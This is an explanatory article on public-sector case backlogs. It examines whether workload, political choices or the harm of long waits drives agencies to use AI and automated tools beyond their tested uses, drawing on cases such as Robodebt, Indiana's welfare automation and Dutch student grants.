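# Caseload backlogs and the use of AI beyond validated uses in public institutions

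## What a backlog is and what counts as a validated use

Courts, welfare agencies, tax authorities and immigration offices spend much of their time deciding individual cases, such as whether a defendant is guilty, whether someone is too ill to work, or whether a refugee may stay. Many of them receive more cases than their staff can decide, and the undecided ones accumulate in a backlog. Many also use software to sort and summarise files, draft letters and sometimes decide cases outright. This software ranges from simple programmed rules to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

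A test of such a tool covers a particular job, particular people's files and particular working conditions. The worry is that an office under pressure from a backlog will use the tool outside those limits, where nobody knows how well it works. Some people think workload does push offices to do this. Others blame political decisions, and still others think long waits do enough harm to make wider use worth the risk. Some researchers also see this as one route to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces human work in them.

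### Counting the queue

The arithmetic is simple. Over a month,

change in pending cases = cases received − cases decided.

An office that receives 1,000 cases in a month and decides 900 ends the month with 100 more pending cases than it started with. Any working office has some cases in progress, because gathering evidence and hearing people take time. The backlog is the part of the pending caseload above that normal level. As long as the normal level stays the same, cases received minus cases decided gives the change in both the backlog and the pending caseload.

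Deciding what is normal is harder. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) aims to process a disability claim within 125 days and counts it as backlogged after that. In mid-2026 the number of backlogged claims fell below 70,000, according to the Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*. They made up 11.6% of all pending claims, which implies a total of around 600,000. If the VA had set the threshold at 60 days, the same claims would have produced a larger backlog.

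Elsewhere, official figures often give the whole pending caseload, and ministers and newspapers call that the backlog. The Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). At the end of 2019 it had 38,341. The equation roughly fits the court's figures for 2025. The court received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, a difference of 6,203, while the open caseload rose by 5,990. The two numbers differ because the ministry counts the live cases on its system rather than subtracting completed cases from those received.

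The same series shows a backlog growing for two different reasons. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the court completed 76,572 cases, down from 97,373 the year before, while receipts fell much less. In 2025 it completed far more cases than in 2019, but the backlog still grew because receipts had also risen. The size of the backlog alone doesn't show whether the court has slowed down or received more new work, though the two problems might need different remedies.

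The US Social Security Administration said in a press release of 27 May 2026 that it had 853,000 initial disability claims pending, down a third from 1.27 million (NTD, *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes*, 2026). In March it had given a figure of 830,000 (Washington Examiner, *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, 2026). Either the backlog had started growing again by May or the agency had changed what it counted.

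Asylum figures need the most care. At the end of June 2026, 40,168 people in the UK were waiting for an initial decision, 77% fewer than at the peak in June 2023, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026). The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), published in late November, gives a more recent, rounded figure of 41,000. The 40,168 people were covered by 32,401 applications, because family members can share one. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* generally counts applications, since officials take one decision on each, but counts people for questions such as how many need housing.

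When the Home Office refuses a claim, the claimant leaves this queue and may join the queue for appeals. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reported 90,341 asylum appeals in the system on the same June date, more than 17 times the level at the start of the decade. The Home Office's queue can therefore shrink while the tribunal's grows to a record. People also leave the first queue by withdrawing their claims, so "decided" in the equation means "closed for any reason".

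### Kinds of tool, and how much they take over

"AI" in government covers very different programs. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, which fall into three broad families: fixed rules, statistical scores and language models. Each family needs a different kind of test.

In a fixed-rule system, programmers write the logic by hand. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to determine benefit eligibility, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used a formula to calculate welfare debts. An expert can read every rule but can't tell from the rules alone how they will affect people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

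Statistical risk scores are based on past records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a formula its developers fitted to old child welfare files. Auditors can inspect the weight the formula gives each variable. Other scores come from models too complicated for even experts to follow, so auditors can examine them only by entering cases and checking the resulting scores. Both kinds of score reproduce the patterns in the records they are based on, including any unfairness.

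Language models differ again, because an outside company has usually trained them for general purposes before any agency adopts them. This makes them easy to adopt, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that it also tempts agencies to rely on the supplier's general benchmark results instead of testing the model on the local job. Their example is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to help business owners with local regulations. The city had not tested it enough on that subject, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agents, which are language models that can also carry out a series of actions in other computer systems, are even harder to test. Rystrøm and colleagues found no evaluation that accurately measures how well agents do administrative work.

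How much of an official's work a tool takes over is separate from how the tool was built. A crude hand-written rule can decide cases while the newest language model only sorts the post. The tools that take over least sort cases, sending each one to a team or a queue. Others summarise files that an official would otherwise have read. Some go further and draft the letter or the reasons, and those that take over most decide the case. Sorting can also cause harm, because a tool that puts someone at the bottom of a queue that never clears has in effect refused them.

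An AI tool provides decision support when it produces a score, summary or draft that an official is supposed to weigh before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without anyone judging the individual case. In practice, the difference is human review, a check by an official who has the time, information and authority to reject the tool's output. A signature from someone with half a minute and no access to the file does not meet that definition, even if the office's official process counts it as review.

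### What a test has to pin down

A validated use is the task, the group of people and the working conditions in which someone has tested a tool and found it good enough. Suppose a benefits office has to renew every sickness benefit claim once a year. It buys a tool that scores each renewal from 0 to 100. A high score means the claimant's circumstances have probably changed enough that an official needs to read the whole file. Files that score under 30 go to a short queue, where an official spends 20 minutes on each before deciding. The others get a full examination.

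The office first tries the tool on 1,000 old renewals. Experienced officials, who cannot see the scores, read all of them in full and conclude that 100 needed a full reading.

| | Needed full examination | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sent to full examination | 95 | 90 | 185 |
| Tool sent to short queue | 5 | 810 | 815 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Officials would read 185 files in full instead of 1,000, which would save an office with a backlog a lot of work. The testers have to write down five things for anyone to rely on the result.

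A validated use is specific to the task and population for which the AI tool was tested. For example, a tool might be tested on picking out renewals that need a full reading, among adults under 60 who have drawn the benefit for at least two years. That test doesn't show whether the tool can identify who is lying, or even who is entitled to the money.

The tool was right on 905 files out of 1,000, or 90.5%, but a tool that sent every file to the short queue would have been right on 90%. The testers therefore need an error measure that separates the two kinds of mistake. This tool missed 5% of the files that needed a full examination and needlessly flagged 10% of those that did not. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the office has to judge because testing cannot settle it.

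The working conditions include the 20 minutes per file and the official's access to the original documents. As a safeguard, a second official in this office re-reads one in ten of the short-queue files in full. With only 5 misses among 815 files, that sample would include at least one of them in only about four batches out of ten. The re-reading is mainly useful because it would soon show if misses became common.

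### Four ways past the test

Use beyond validation means using a tool for a task, on people, or under conditions that its tests did not cover. The invented office can do this in four ways, none of which requires changing the software.

It can give the tool a new task. The fraud team, short of leads, asks for the list of high scorers and starts investigating from the top. But a score may be high because the claimant has moved house or become more ill, and nobody has checked whether high scorers are more dishonest than the rest. The gradual spread of a system to purposes other than its original one is usually called function creep, or mission creep.

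The office can apply the tool to new people. First-time claims are piling up, so it runs those through the tool too. If 400 of every 1,000 first-time claims need a full examination and the tool's two error rates stay the same, which is a generous assumption, the tool misses 20 claims per 1,000 instead of 5. The short queue shrinks to 560 files, so the share of wrongly sorted files in it rises from 0.6% to 3.6%. The real share could well be higher, because the office measured those error rates on long-standing claimants.

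A backlog can lead an office to drop a safeguard. The one-in-ten re-reading takes staff time, and in a bad month a manager may suspend it until the queue comes down. Nothing visibly changes and the tool makes the same mistakes as before, but the office no longer has the check that would have shown whether they were increasing.

Advice can also come to be treated as the decision. Officials notice that short-queue files are almost always fine and start renewing them unopened. Or the office starts automatically suspending payment for anyone who scores 30 or more. That flag works well enough for choosing which files to read, but it is a terrible basis for stopping someone's income, because on the test figures nearly half of the people in that group (90 of 185) did not even need a full examination.

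Using a tool for a new task or a new group of people usually requires someone's approval, which leaves a record and gives others a chance to object. Safeguards can lapse, and officials can start treating advice as a decision, simply because many of them are hurrying, so an outsider will probably find those changes harder to detect. A tool may still work well outside its validated use, for example on first-time claims, but the office does not know whether it will, and any errors will fall on the people whose claims it is deciding.

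### How common the tools are, and how often anyone reports results

For *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, collected 200 examples of AI use across 11 functions of government, including tax administration, public services and justice. The examples are not a representative sample, and the paper warns against generalising from them. It also cites a 2024 OECD finding that governments in two-thirds of member countries had begun exploring AI to make their internal processes more efficient.

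The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that 58% of the nearly 1,500 public-sector uses in a European Commission database were in planning, development or pilot (a limited trial before ordinary use). The share in full operation was rising, so these counts may well understate present use. When OECD analysts went back to examples from their own earlier work, they found few updated reports on how the pilots had turned out, and often had to rely on press releases and news coverage to learn whether a tool was running. They point out that, without better monitoring, governments may scale up approaches that trials have already discredited.

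Justice supplied more of the 200 examples than OECD analysts might have expected, given how risky AI is in that field. They suggest one reason may be that courts have fairly well-structured data. Another may be the backlog, because caseloads grow while budgets and staff do not, which puts administrators under intense pressure to try any technology that might raise output. The analysts did not test this explanation.

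## The view that workload pushes agencies beyond validated uses

Some people think that an agency with too many cases will gradually start using a tool beyond its validated use without anyone intending it. Officials are short of time and the tool saves it, so each small extension looks sensible to whoever approves it.

The idea is older than AI. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argues that because public services are mostly free, demand for them is in theory unlimited, so agencies have to ration them. Much of the rationing falls to street-level bureaucrats, his name for the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have some freedom in how they apply the rules.

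Some agencies ration services openly. One New York City welfare office shut its doors at noon rather than admit more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process that day. More often, officials ration their attention. Legal aid lawyers are supposed to pursue every remedy open to a client, but if they did that for everyone, they would have no time for new clients. Lipsky thought most managers in this position would face great pressure to choose quantity over quality, because they find it hard to measure what a good service is worth. He also suggested that even stereotyping may be partly a shortcut for coping with stressful work.

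Staff can also take shortcuts that follow a rule but defeat its purpose. Boston's housing inspectors had to try more than once to reach anyone who complained, a rule meant to protect tenants. Some learned to telephone when the person was probably out, or to arrive late for appointments, so that they could drop the case after three failed visits.

Pressure doesn't always make staff work faster. At one Boston advice centre, they stretched out their interviews to put off meeting the next client. But Lipsky believed heavy workloads more often reduce the individual attention people get.

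### From the official's shortcut to the designer's

In the offices Lipsky described, a shortcut affected the people one official dealt with. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened when Dutch agencies moved officials' judgements into software.

Their main example is student grants. Officials used to judge each applicant personally. They sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s the computer proposed decisions, and officials, though still formally responsible, in practice pressed a button to accept them. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal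 objection.

The change came partly because more students had become eligible and applications rose, and partly because automating each step required the office to standardise the step before it. To print letters automatically, the office needed a fixed set of possible decisions. With that set, officials could assess more cases by a standard method, and the office then knew exactly which facts to ask for on the form.

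Vague rules still needed interpretation, but a system designer now interpreted them once for every student. The designers programmed the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread the same rules would have affected only his or her own applicants.

Bovens and Zouridis saw some benefits in this change. A computer can't see whether an applicant came by car, which one head of department had treated as grounds for refusing a grant. They also cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when officials had full support from fixed-rule systems. They thought a large caseload alone was not enough to cause the change. It also took a dominant group of lawyers and system designers, backed by managers who wanted efficiency, and the change was easier where the law already had an if-then form.

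The 1986 law set out the new process in detail, so it was public. Function creep is harder to see. Bert-Jaap Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. For Koops, it differs from innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge how much has changed, and so don't discuss it as they should. A backlog could make that more likely, because an office can present almost any change as a way to get through the queue.

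### How an office comes to depend on a tool

Suppose the invented sickness benefits office from the previous section has 1,000 renewals to decide each month, and that reading a file in full takes two hours. Without the tool, the work takes 2,000 hours a month. The office has a backlog, and its ministry sets a target for clearing it.

The pilot does save time. The 185 files that the tool sends for full examination take 370 hours, and the 815 in the short queue, at 20 minutes each, take about 272. The one-in-ten re-reading takes another 163. The total is 805 hours, a saving of about 60%.

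Managers then plan their staffing around the saving, budgeting for 805 hours a month and not replacing people who leave. In real agencies, the staff shortage may come before the tool. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a review of AI in US state and local government for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, found that unreliable and declining funding had made automation especially attractive. Idaho's head of human resources told the *New York Times* that she was looking for ways to provide services, including enrolling residents in state benefits, with fewer people. Managers who already can't fill vacancies will find it hard to accept a trial that goes badly.

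Next, the pilot's checks start to look too slow. Suppose 1,250 renewals arrive in one month, more than the office has the hours to process. Suspending the re-reading would free 163 hours, enough for about 250 more renewals.

*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes something similar in Swedish surveillance law. A 2007 law let the security service monitor people who had not yet committed a crime, but only if it had particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious one. An evaluation found that this standard was hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 legislators replaced it with a looser one. Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback, in which lawmakers keep the purpose of a power much the same but weaken its limits because they make it less effective. His account does not involve caseloads,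 so it supports only the claim that people come to see a safeguard as the obstacle.

Human review can weaken in the same way. In 2025 Nevada was developing a tool for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool would transcribe hearings, summarise the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim, and an official would then accept or override the recommendation. Shorey reports that legal experts warn reviewers may feel they have to hurry when the system is meant to speed things up. That would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

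Once the office has cleared its easy cases, managers with a target to meet give the tool the harder ones that remain. For more than a decade, the US Social Security Administration has used a model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that officials can decide them sooner. Shorey notes that experts count this among the most successful uses of AI in government, but also that it favours common conditions over more complex diagnoses, such as mental illness. Shorey doesn't report that Social Security has extended the model to harder cases. In the invented office, managers do this when they run first-time claims through the tool.

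If the office stopped using the tool now, the backlog would return. With 805 hours a month, it could decide about 400 renewals, and the other 600 would join the backlog every month. Hiring would help eventually, but new officials need training, and the people who could have trained them may have left. Koops relates function creep to ratchet effects, in which a change is much easier to make than to undo.

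Mistakes can push agencies further beyond validated uses by creating more work. When Indiana replaced its caseworkers' interviews for Medicaid and food aid with online forms and a call centre, denials rose by 50%, according to Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which Shorey cites. The remaining state employees had to correct the errors, and many burned out and left.

No agency in Shorey's review goes through this whole sequence. Evidence supports several of the steps, but it comes from different places, and the order is a hypothesis.

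Staff can also start using AI without a pilot. In an October 2023 survey, mayors reported that only 2% of cities were using AI. In a September 2024 survey, more than half of senior federal, state and local government workers said they regularly used AI applications. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Shorey thinks the difference partly reflects growth, and possibly also staff using AI for daily tasks without formal approval. An overworked official who pastes a long file into a chatbot is taking one of the shortcuts Lipsky describes, and if nobody has tested the chatbot on that task, the official is using it beyond its validated uses.

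### When the queue itself changes the conditions

An office can also move outside the conditions in which a tool was tested without anyone choosing to. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two towns apply for help, and a risk score marks 400 from the first town and 100 from the second as urgent. Officials take the urgent cases first and choose among the rest by lot. If they have time for 1,250 cases, they decide all 500 urgent ones and half of the others, which covers 70% of applicants from the first town and 55% from the second. If they have time for only 500, they cover 40% and 10%. With less time, people in the first town go from being about 1.3 times as likely as people in the second to get a decision to being four times as likely, although the scores and the rule are the same.

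*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares, in general mathematical terms, a strict ranking, which serves each category in full before moving to the next, with a weighted rule, which reserves a share for every category. Under strict ranking, the relative gap between two groups can become extremely large as resources shrink, even though the gap in percentage points stays modest. The weighted rule avoids this because every category always gets something.

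The paper illustrates this with shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. If the city housed families before single adults and had homes for only 5% of people in shelters, about 5.5% of refugees would get one, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, but someone waiting for a home would see that refugees were 26% more likely to get one. Splitting the homes 70:30 between families and single adults would cut that advantage to 13%. The counts are real but the rules are simplified, so these results are calculated effects of ranking, not findings about what the city did.

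Moon and Guha warn against treating efficient ranking as a way of "doing more with less". Their result also means that if an agency checks a score for fairness when it can help most applicants, the check doesn't cover a year when it can help one in twenty. A growing backlog can therefore take a tool outside its validated use even if every official follows the procedure.

### Who pays for waiting and who pays for mistakes

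An agency may find it worthwhile to use AI beyond its validated uses even when this does more harm than good, because other people bear the consequences of most mistakes. The following model illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose each case that waits costs the agency 50, in complaints and missed targets. An untested use of a tool would remove the wait, but it gets 5% of cases wrong and each mistake costs 2,000, mostly to the claimant. That averages 100 per case. The agency notices and pays for only a fifth of this, or 20. It hands the case to the tool whenever

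share of error cost it pays × error rate × cost per error < cost to it of waiting.

Here 0.2 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 20, which is less than 50, so the agency delegates.

| Cost per case | With a backlog | Without a backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, paid by the agency | 50 | 10 |
| Errors, paid by the agency | 20 | 20 |
| Does the agency delegate? | Yes | No |
| Total cost if officials decide | 50 | 10 |
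| Total cost if the tool decides | 100 | 100 |

With a backlog, delegation saves the agency 30 per case but doubles the total cost. Without a backlog, waiting costs the agency only 10 per case, so the same managers with the same tool keep the work themselves. On these figures, the agency makes the harmful choice to delegate whenever waiting costs it between 20 and 100 per case. If waiting costs it 50, the agency would be deterred only if it had to bear more than half the cost of its errors.

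The agency may not know it is making this trade. If it notices only one mistake in five, it will record a true error rate of 5% as 1%, and managers may take that as evidence that the tool works. Mistakes can also stay hidden because the people affected can't tell what went wrong. When Idaho and Arkansas used algorithms to set hours of home care for disabled people, Shorey reports, the programs made drastic cuts without explanation. Idaho at first refused to explain its software, calling it a trade secret. Courts eventually ruled both programs illegal, but the people who sued still understood little about how the programs had reduced their care.

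The model counts only the waiting costs that the agency pays, but Lipsky says the public bears almost all the cost of matching people with services. If each delay also cost the claimant 80, waiting would cost 130 in total, and using the tool would become the better choice despite its errors.

The agency's own cost of 50 also needs an explanation. Lipsky observed that agencies often have little interest in reducing delay, since faster processing would only strain their resources, and that a waiting list can help them argue for more money. An agency will feel that cost mainly when someone outside it, such as a minister or a court, holds it to account for the queue.

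The calculation also omits salaries. If the tool saves 15 per case in staff time, the agency saves 10 + 15 = 25 and pays 20, so delegation is worthwhile even without a backlog. An agency might then go beyond validated uses just to save money.

### What would refute it

Workload is not what pushes agencies beyond validated uses if offices without backlogs go beyond them just as often. A fair test would follow offices with and without backlogs, and count how many of each kind stopped the pilot's checks or used the tool on new groups of people without testing it again. All the offices would need to have the same tool already, because those with backlogs may be more likely to buy one. None of the work described here makes this comparison.

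Offices without backlogs might also use AI beyond its validated uses. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate rather than an exception, since the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. If so, it should appear wherever agencies hold data, whether or not they have a backlog. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the UK campaign organisation Open Rights Group, that the British government is putting speed and appearances ahead of diligence. A wish to look modern could also affect an office that has no backlog.

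Following one office over time would be a weaker test. If the workload view is right, checks should lapse after a backlog grows, but they may not return when it shrinks, because by then the office may have lost the staff to carry them out. It would count against the view if the checks lapsed before the backlog grew.

Even a clear difference between offices might not show that backlogs push agencies beyond validated uses. Lipsky points out that limits on an agency's resources come from decisions about how to allocate money. If the same government cut an office's staff and ordered it to use a tool beyond its validated uses, the office would have both a backlog and an unvalidated use, even if the backlog had not caused that use.

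## The view that political choices, not workload, are the cause

Some researchers think that staff cuts and untested automation usually come from the same political decision. On their view, governments automate to save money or to show voters that they are fighting fraud, and they tolerate the mistakes because the people affected have little power. Where a backlog exists, these researchers argue, ministers either created it when they set the office's budget or cite it afterwards to defend a tool they already wanted.

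### Savings, fraud and people with little power

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes this case in *Automating Inequality*. Russell-Prywata's *Book review automating inequality* explains that Eubanks thinks automated welfare decisions continue a much older American practice of watching and punishing the poor, and may do more harm than nineteenth-century poorhouses. According to the book description on the Social Science Research Council's website, automation also hides poverty and gives the country "ethical distance" from how it treats poor people.

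One of Eubanks's main examples is Indiana, where denials rose by half after the state automated its welfare applications. Mitch Daniels, the governor who outsourced the work to IBM, had opposed public assistance for decades, according to Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*. Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality* reports that the system tripled the rate at which Indiana wrongly denied benefits. Omega Young phoned her local office to say she was in hospital, but the state still cut her off for "failure to cooperate". Eubanks told NPR that Young won her appeal the day after she died.

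Daniels's record shows that he had a motive to shrink welfare before any software was involved. It doesn't show that he wanted wrongful denials, and Indiana eventually ended the contract at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Pacific Standard criticizes Eubanks for being too quick to centre the story on technology. People who blame politics could agree, since they think the government's aim matters more than the tool.

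Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, made a similar argument about many countries. His *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019) describes a "digital welfare state" in which governments use data to watch and punish claimants as well as to pay them. Digitisation, he found, often came with deep cuts to welfare budgets, narrower eligibility and harsher sanctions. He thought governments frequently overstated fraud, and that an agency searching enough records would probably find some inconsistency to hold against a claimant. Sometimes ministers decided to go digital without consulting anyone, or officials treated the change as purely administrative.

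Alston drew on his country visits and some 60 submissions from governments, campaigners and academics. This evidence shows that cuts and digitisation have gone together in several places, but not how often governments digitised without making cuts. According to a UN press release reproduced by Statewatch (2019), the "real motives" behind digitisation are all too often lower welfare spending, surveillance and profits for private companies.

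Governments can also campaign against fraud for years before they adopt a particular tool. Dutch governments paid increasing attention to welfare fraud from the 1990s, according to Fenger and Simonse's *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (2024). A 2014 law imposed heavy penalties even for overpayments caused by administrative error. After the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a parliamentary inquiry found that MPs and the press had "created a hype", as DutchNews reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

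### Changing a policy without announcing it

A government that doesn't want to cut a programme openly can make it harder to use. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) define such burdens as the work of finding out what one is entitled to, filling in forms and supplying proof, and the stress or stigma of dealing with the state. They call the deliberate use of these burdens "hidden politics", because a government can present a new form or check as a technical fix. They found that in Wisconsin the burdens on people claiming Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, changed under three governors in line with each one's political philosophy.

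Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, give a much older example of a hidden limit. From 1930, the US State Department told its consuls in Germany to issue no more than 10% of the visas that the law allowed. The consuls could keep to this limit without Congress lowering the legal quota by insisting on paperwork, including police records that Jewish refugees could hardly request safely from the Nazi authorities.

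American tax filing is hard to explain by workload alone. The government already holds enough information to work out the tax for about 40% of taxpayers. California tried doing this from 2005 with ReadyReturn, and found these returns far cheaper to process than paper ones. If workload were enough to make agencies automate, other states should have copied the scheme. Some were interested, but according to its designer they stopped calling after Intuit, which sells tax-preparation software, campaigned against it. Anti-tax groups also opposed this kind of filing. So a tool that saves staff time may fail for political reasons, although workload could still matter where nobody powerful objects.

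In other cases nobody seems to have wanted the harm. Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, examine how the data system behind the Dutch civil registry excludes people from services. A summary of Widlak's talk *The Digital Cage* describes Esther, a model citizen who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. Many offices rely on the same records, and the government can neither see the problems this causes nor correct the errors. Nouws (2022) uses "digital cage" for this rigidity and treats the wrong decisions as unintended. Widlak blames "ignorance and negligence", which is a weaker charge than Eubanks's, but a government that learns of such errors and leaves the system as it is still makes a choice.

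A flawed tool can stay in use partly because it is cheap. Australia has long used a score to sort unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work. A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) discusses why the tool changed so little in the nearly two decades after researchers first pointed out its risks. It cites an argument that the main reasons were low cost and the difficulty of changing an established approach, and adds that there was little appetite for designing a replacement with claimants.

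### How a forecast becomes a quota

A government's wish to save money reaches a particular office through the budget. Suppose a finance ministry has to estimate how much a new system for finding benefit overpayments will bring in. It multiplies three guesses:

forecast saving = people reviewed × share who owe money × average debt.

If a ministry expects 100,000 reviews to find that 40% of people owe money, with an average debt of $1,500, it will forecast $60 million in revenue. The ministry includes this in the budget, and the government commits the money to other spending. If officials then check cases properly and find that only 20% of people owe anything, the system will bring in $30 million, leaving the budget $30 million short.

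The agency can admit that the forecast was wrong, review twice as many people with the same staff and spend half as much time on each, or lower its standard of proof. Of the 100,000 people, 20,000 owe money and 80,000 don't. If the agency also bills a quarter of those 80,000, perhaps by treating anyone who fails to reply as having admitted the debt, it will have 40,000 debts and meet its forecast, even if nobody set a formal quota. Half of the debts will be false, but the total will be the same as if the forecast had been right.

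Australia's Robodebt scheme partly fits this view. The welfare agency had compared benefit records with tax records since the 1990s, and officials examined each mismatch before deciding whether someone owed money. The 2015 budget forecast a net saving of A$1.7 billion over five years from stricter enforcement. Under the new system, which started in 2016, the agency often skipped that examination and left people to prove that they owed nothing, according to Whiteford's *Debt by design* (2021). The agency was now often treating mismatches as decisions, when they had previously served as advice to officials.

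Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that senior officials knew how much the government wanted the savings, which "became de facto targets". Under pressure to "just get it done", they set their concerns aside. The government measured success by gross savings rather than accuracy. Whiteford adds that the same budget promised to fund a computer upgrade from the department's existing resources, so Robodebt arguably helped pay for the upgrade. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that a later Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) blamed a political culture that scapegoated welfare recipients.

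In the Australian case, unlike the invented one, the weaker standard of proof was part of the scheme from the start, so the forecast may have relied on it rather than led to it. The target better explains why officials continued the scheme after complaints began in late 2016.

### Whether the two causes are one chain

Someone who holds the workload view can accept most of this. Officials feel a budget cut as workload, because fewer of them have to handle the same number of files. Ministers cut the budget, staff leave, a backlog grows, and the remaining officials start using the tool beyond its validated use. In this case the political decision increases the workload, and both contribute to the unvalidated use. A savings target can have the same effect, as when the invented agency had to double its reviews with the same staff.

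Some of the evidence from the political side fits this reply. According to Gizmodo Australia, Eubanks found that more US states were automating as the need for public services rose, as the workload view would predict. Herd and Moynihan think that burdens come from a lack of administrative capacity as well as from politics. When the Affordable Care Act expanded US health insurance, states that opposed the law used procedures to make enrolling difficult. But some states that supported it also struggled to make their systems accessible, and the Obama administration's own launch of the federal insurance exchange was a disaster. People trying to enrol could have had similar trouble in either kind of state.

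Political choices may also involve more than ministers giving orders and officials carrying them out. Whiteford thinks a technical proposal like Robodebt probably came from within the bureaucracy and appealed to ministers who were keen to reduce the deficit. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* argues that individual bad motives can't account for the scheme, and blames a culture created by decades of New Public Management reforms, which brought business methods into government.

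The choice of remedy depends on whether political aims cause harm only through workload. If they do, hiring enough staff should prevent the harm, even if ministers still want the savings. If the aims also cause harm directly, extra staff may pursue the same target faster. Robodebt gives some support to the second possibility. According to Whiteford, the government gave the agency extra money to carry out the scheme, partly for more staff, and the agency still dropped the check.

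### Four tests

Evidence on four questions can help to tell the two causes apart.

| Question | Points to workload | Points to political choice |
|---|---|---|
| What reason did the decision papers give? | Delays and undecided cases | Savings, or a campaign against fraud |
| Was there a backlog beforehand? | Yes, and it was growing | No, or the decision itself created it |
| When did the office lose staff? | Before it automated | Afterwards, as the plan intended |
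| Whom did the errors favour? | Neither side consistently | Mostly the treasury |

Documents written before the decision are much better evidence than statements made after a tool has become controversial. Even then, the stated reason may not be the real one. Australian ministers said that Robodebt protected the "integrity" of the welfare system, but Whiteford finds no evidence that overpayments had been growing and thinks the real aim was to reduce the budget deficit. In some of the cases Alston heard about, officials had moved to digital systems without significant policy discussion, so there may be no useful documents.

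The backlog test requires a count from before the decision and a check of what the agency was counting. From 2010–11, the Australian agency could store mismatches between tax and benefit records, and in 2015 it proposed reviewing all of them. The mismatches became a caseload only when the government decided to pursue them. Officials had never worked through them, but they were not a backlog, because a backlog consists of cases that an office has received. Nobody had applied for anything or was waiting for an answer.

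The timing of staff cuts is harder to interpret. If an office lost staff before adopting the tool, its officials were short of time, but the same ministers may have planned both steps. If it lost staff afterwards, the tool may have been a way to cut jobs, or managers may have stopped replacing people once it seemed to work. Knowing whether the original plan counted on the cuts therefore helps. Indiana's did, because replacing local caseworkers was part of its deal with IBM. The chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute describes drastic staff cuts in Australia in the years before Robodebt, which fits the workload view. But computers helped to protect claimants from the worst errors during those years, and the chapter blames the later rush to go digital.

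Overworked officials should make some mistakes in each direction, so errors that nearly all favour the treasury are suspicious. When Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud accused people without human review, 93% of the accusations were wrong, and 44% were wrong when a person was involved, according to Jotwell. But a system built only to detect fraud can't detect underpayments, so the direction of its errors partly reflects what officials decided to look for. In a test case against Robodebt, the agency had billed a former student for more than A$3,200, and its own records later showed that it had underpaid her by A$480. Ontario's auditor found errors worth about C$140 million in the province's automated welfare system, but Alston, who cites the figure, doesn't separate overpayments from underpayments, so it doesn't show whether the errors mostly favoured the treasury.

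Workload can produce one-sided errors too. The shortcuts taken by the Boston housing inspectors Lipsky described hurt tenants and never landlords, although the inspectors gained only time. The cause may be clearer from what an agency did after it learned that its errors ran in one direction. If it kept collecting debts that it knew were probably false, a shortage of time is a poor explanation.

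## The view that long waits justify wider use of AI

British ministers, several senior judges and some legal scholars know that AI tools make mistakes and still want public offices to use them more widely. They argue that long waits also harm people, and that officials working without AI already get many cases wrong. On this view, an office that delays using a promising tool to run more tests also does harm, though the people harmed are less likely to make the news.

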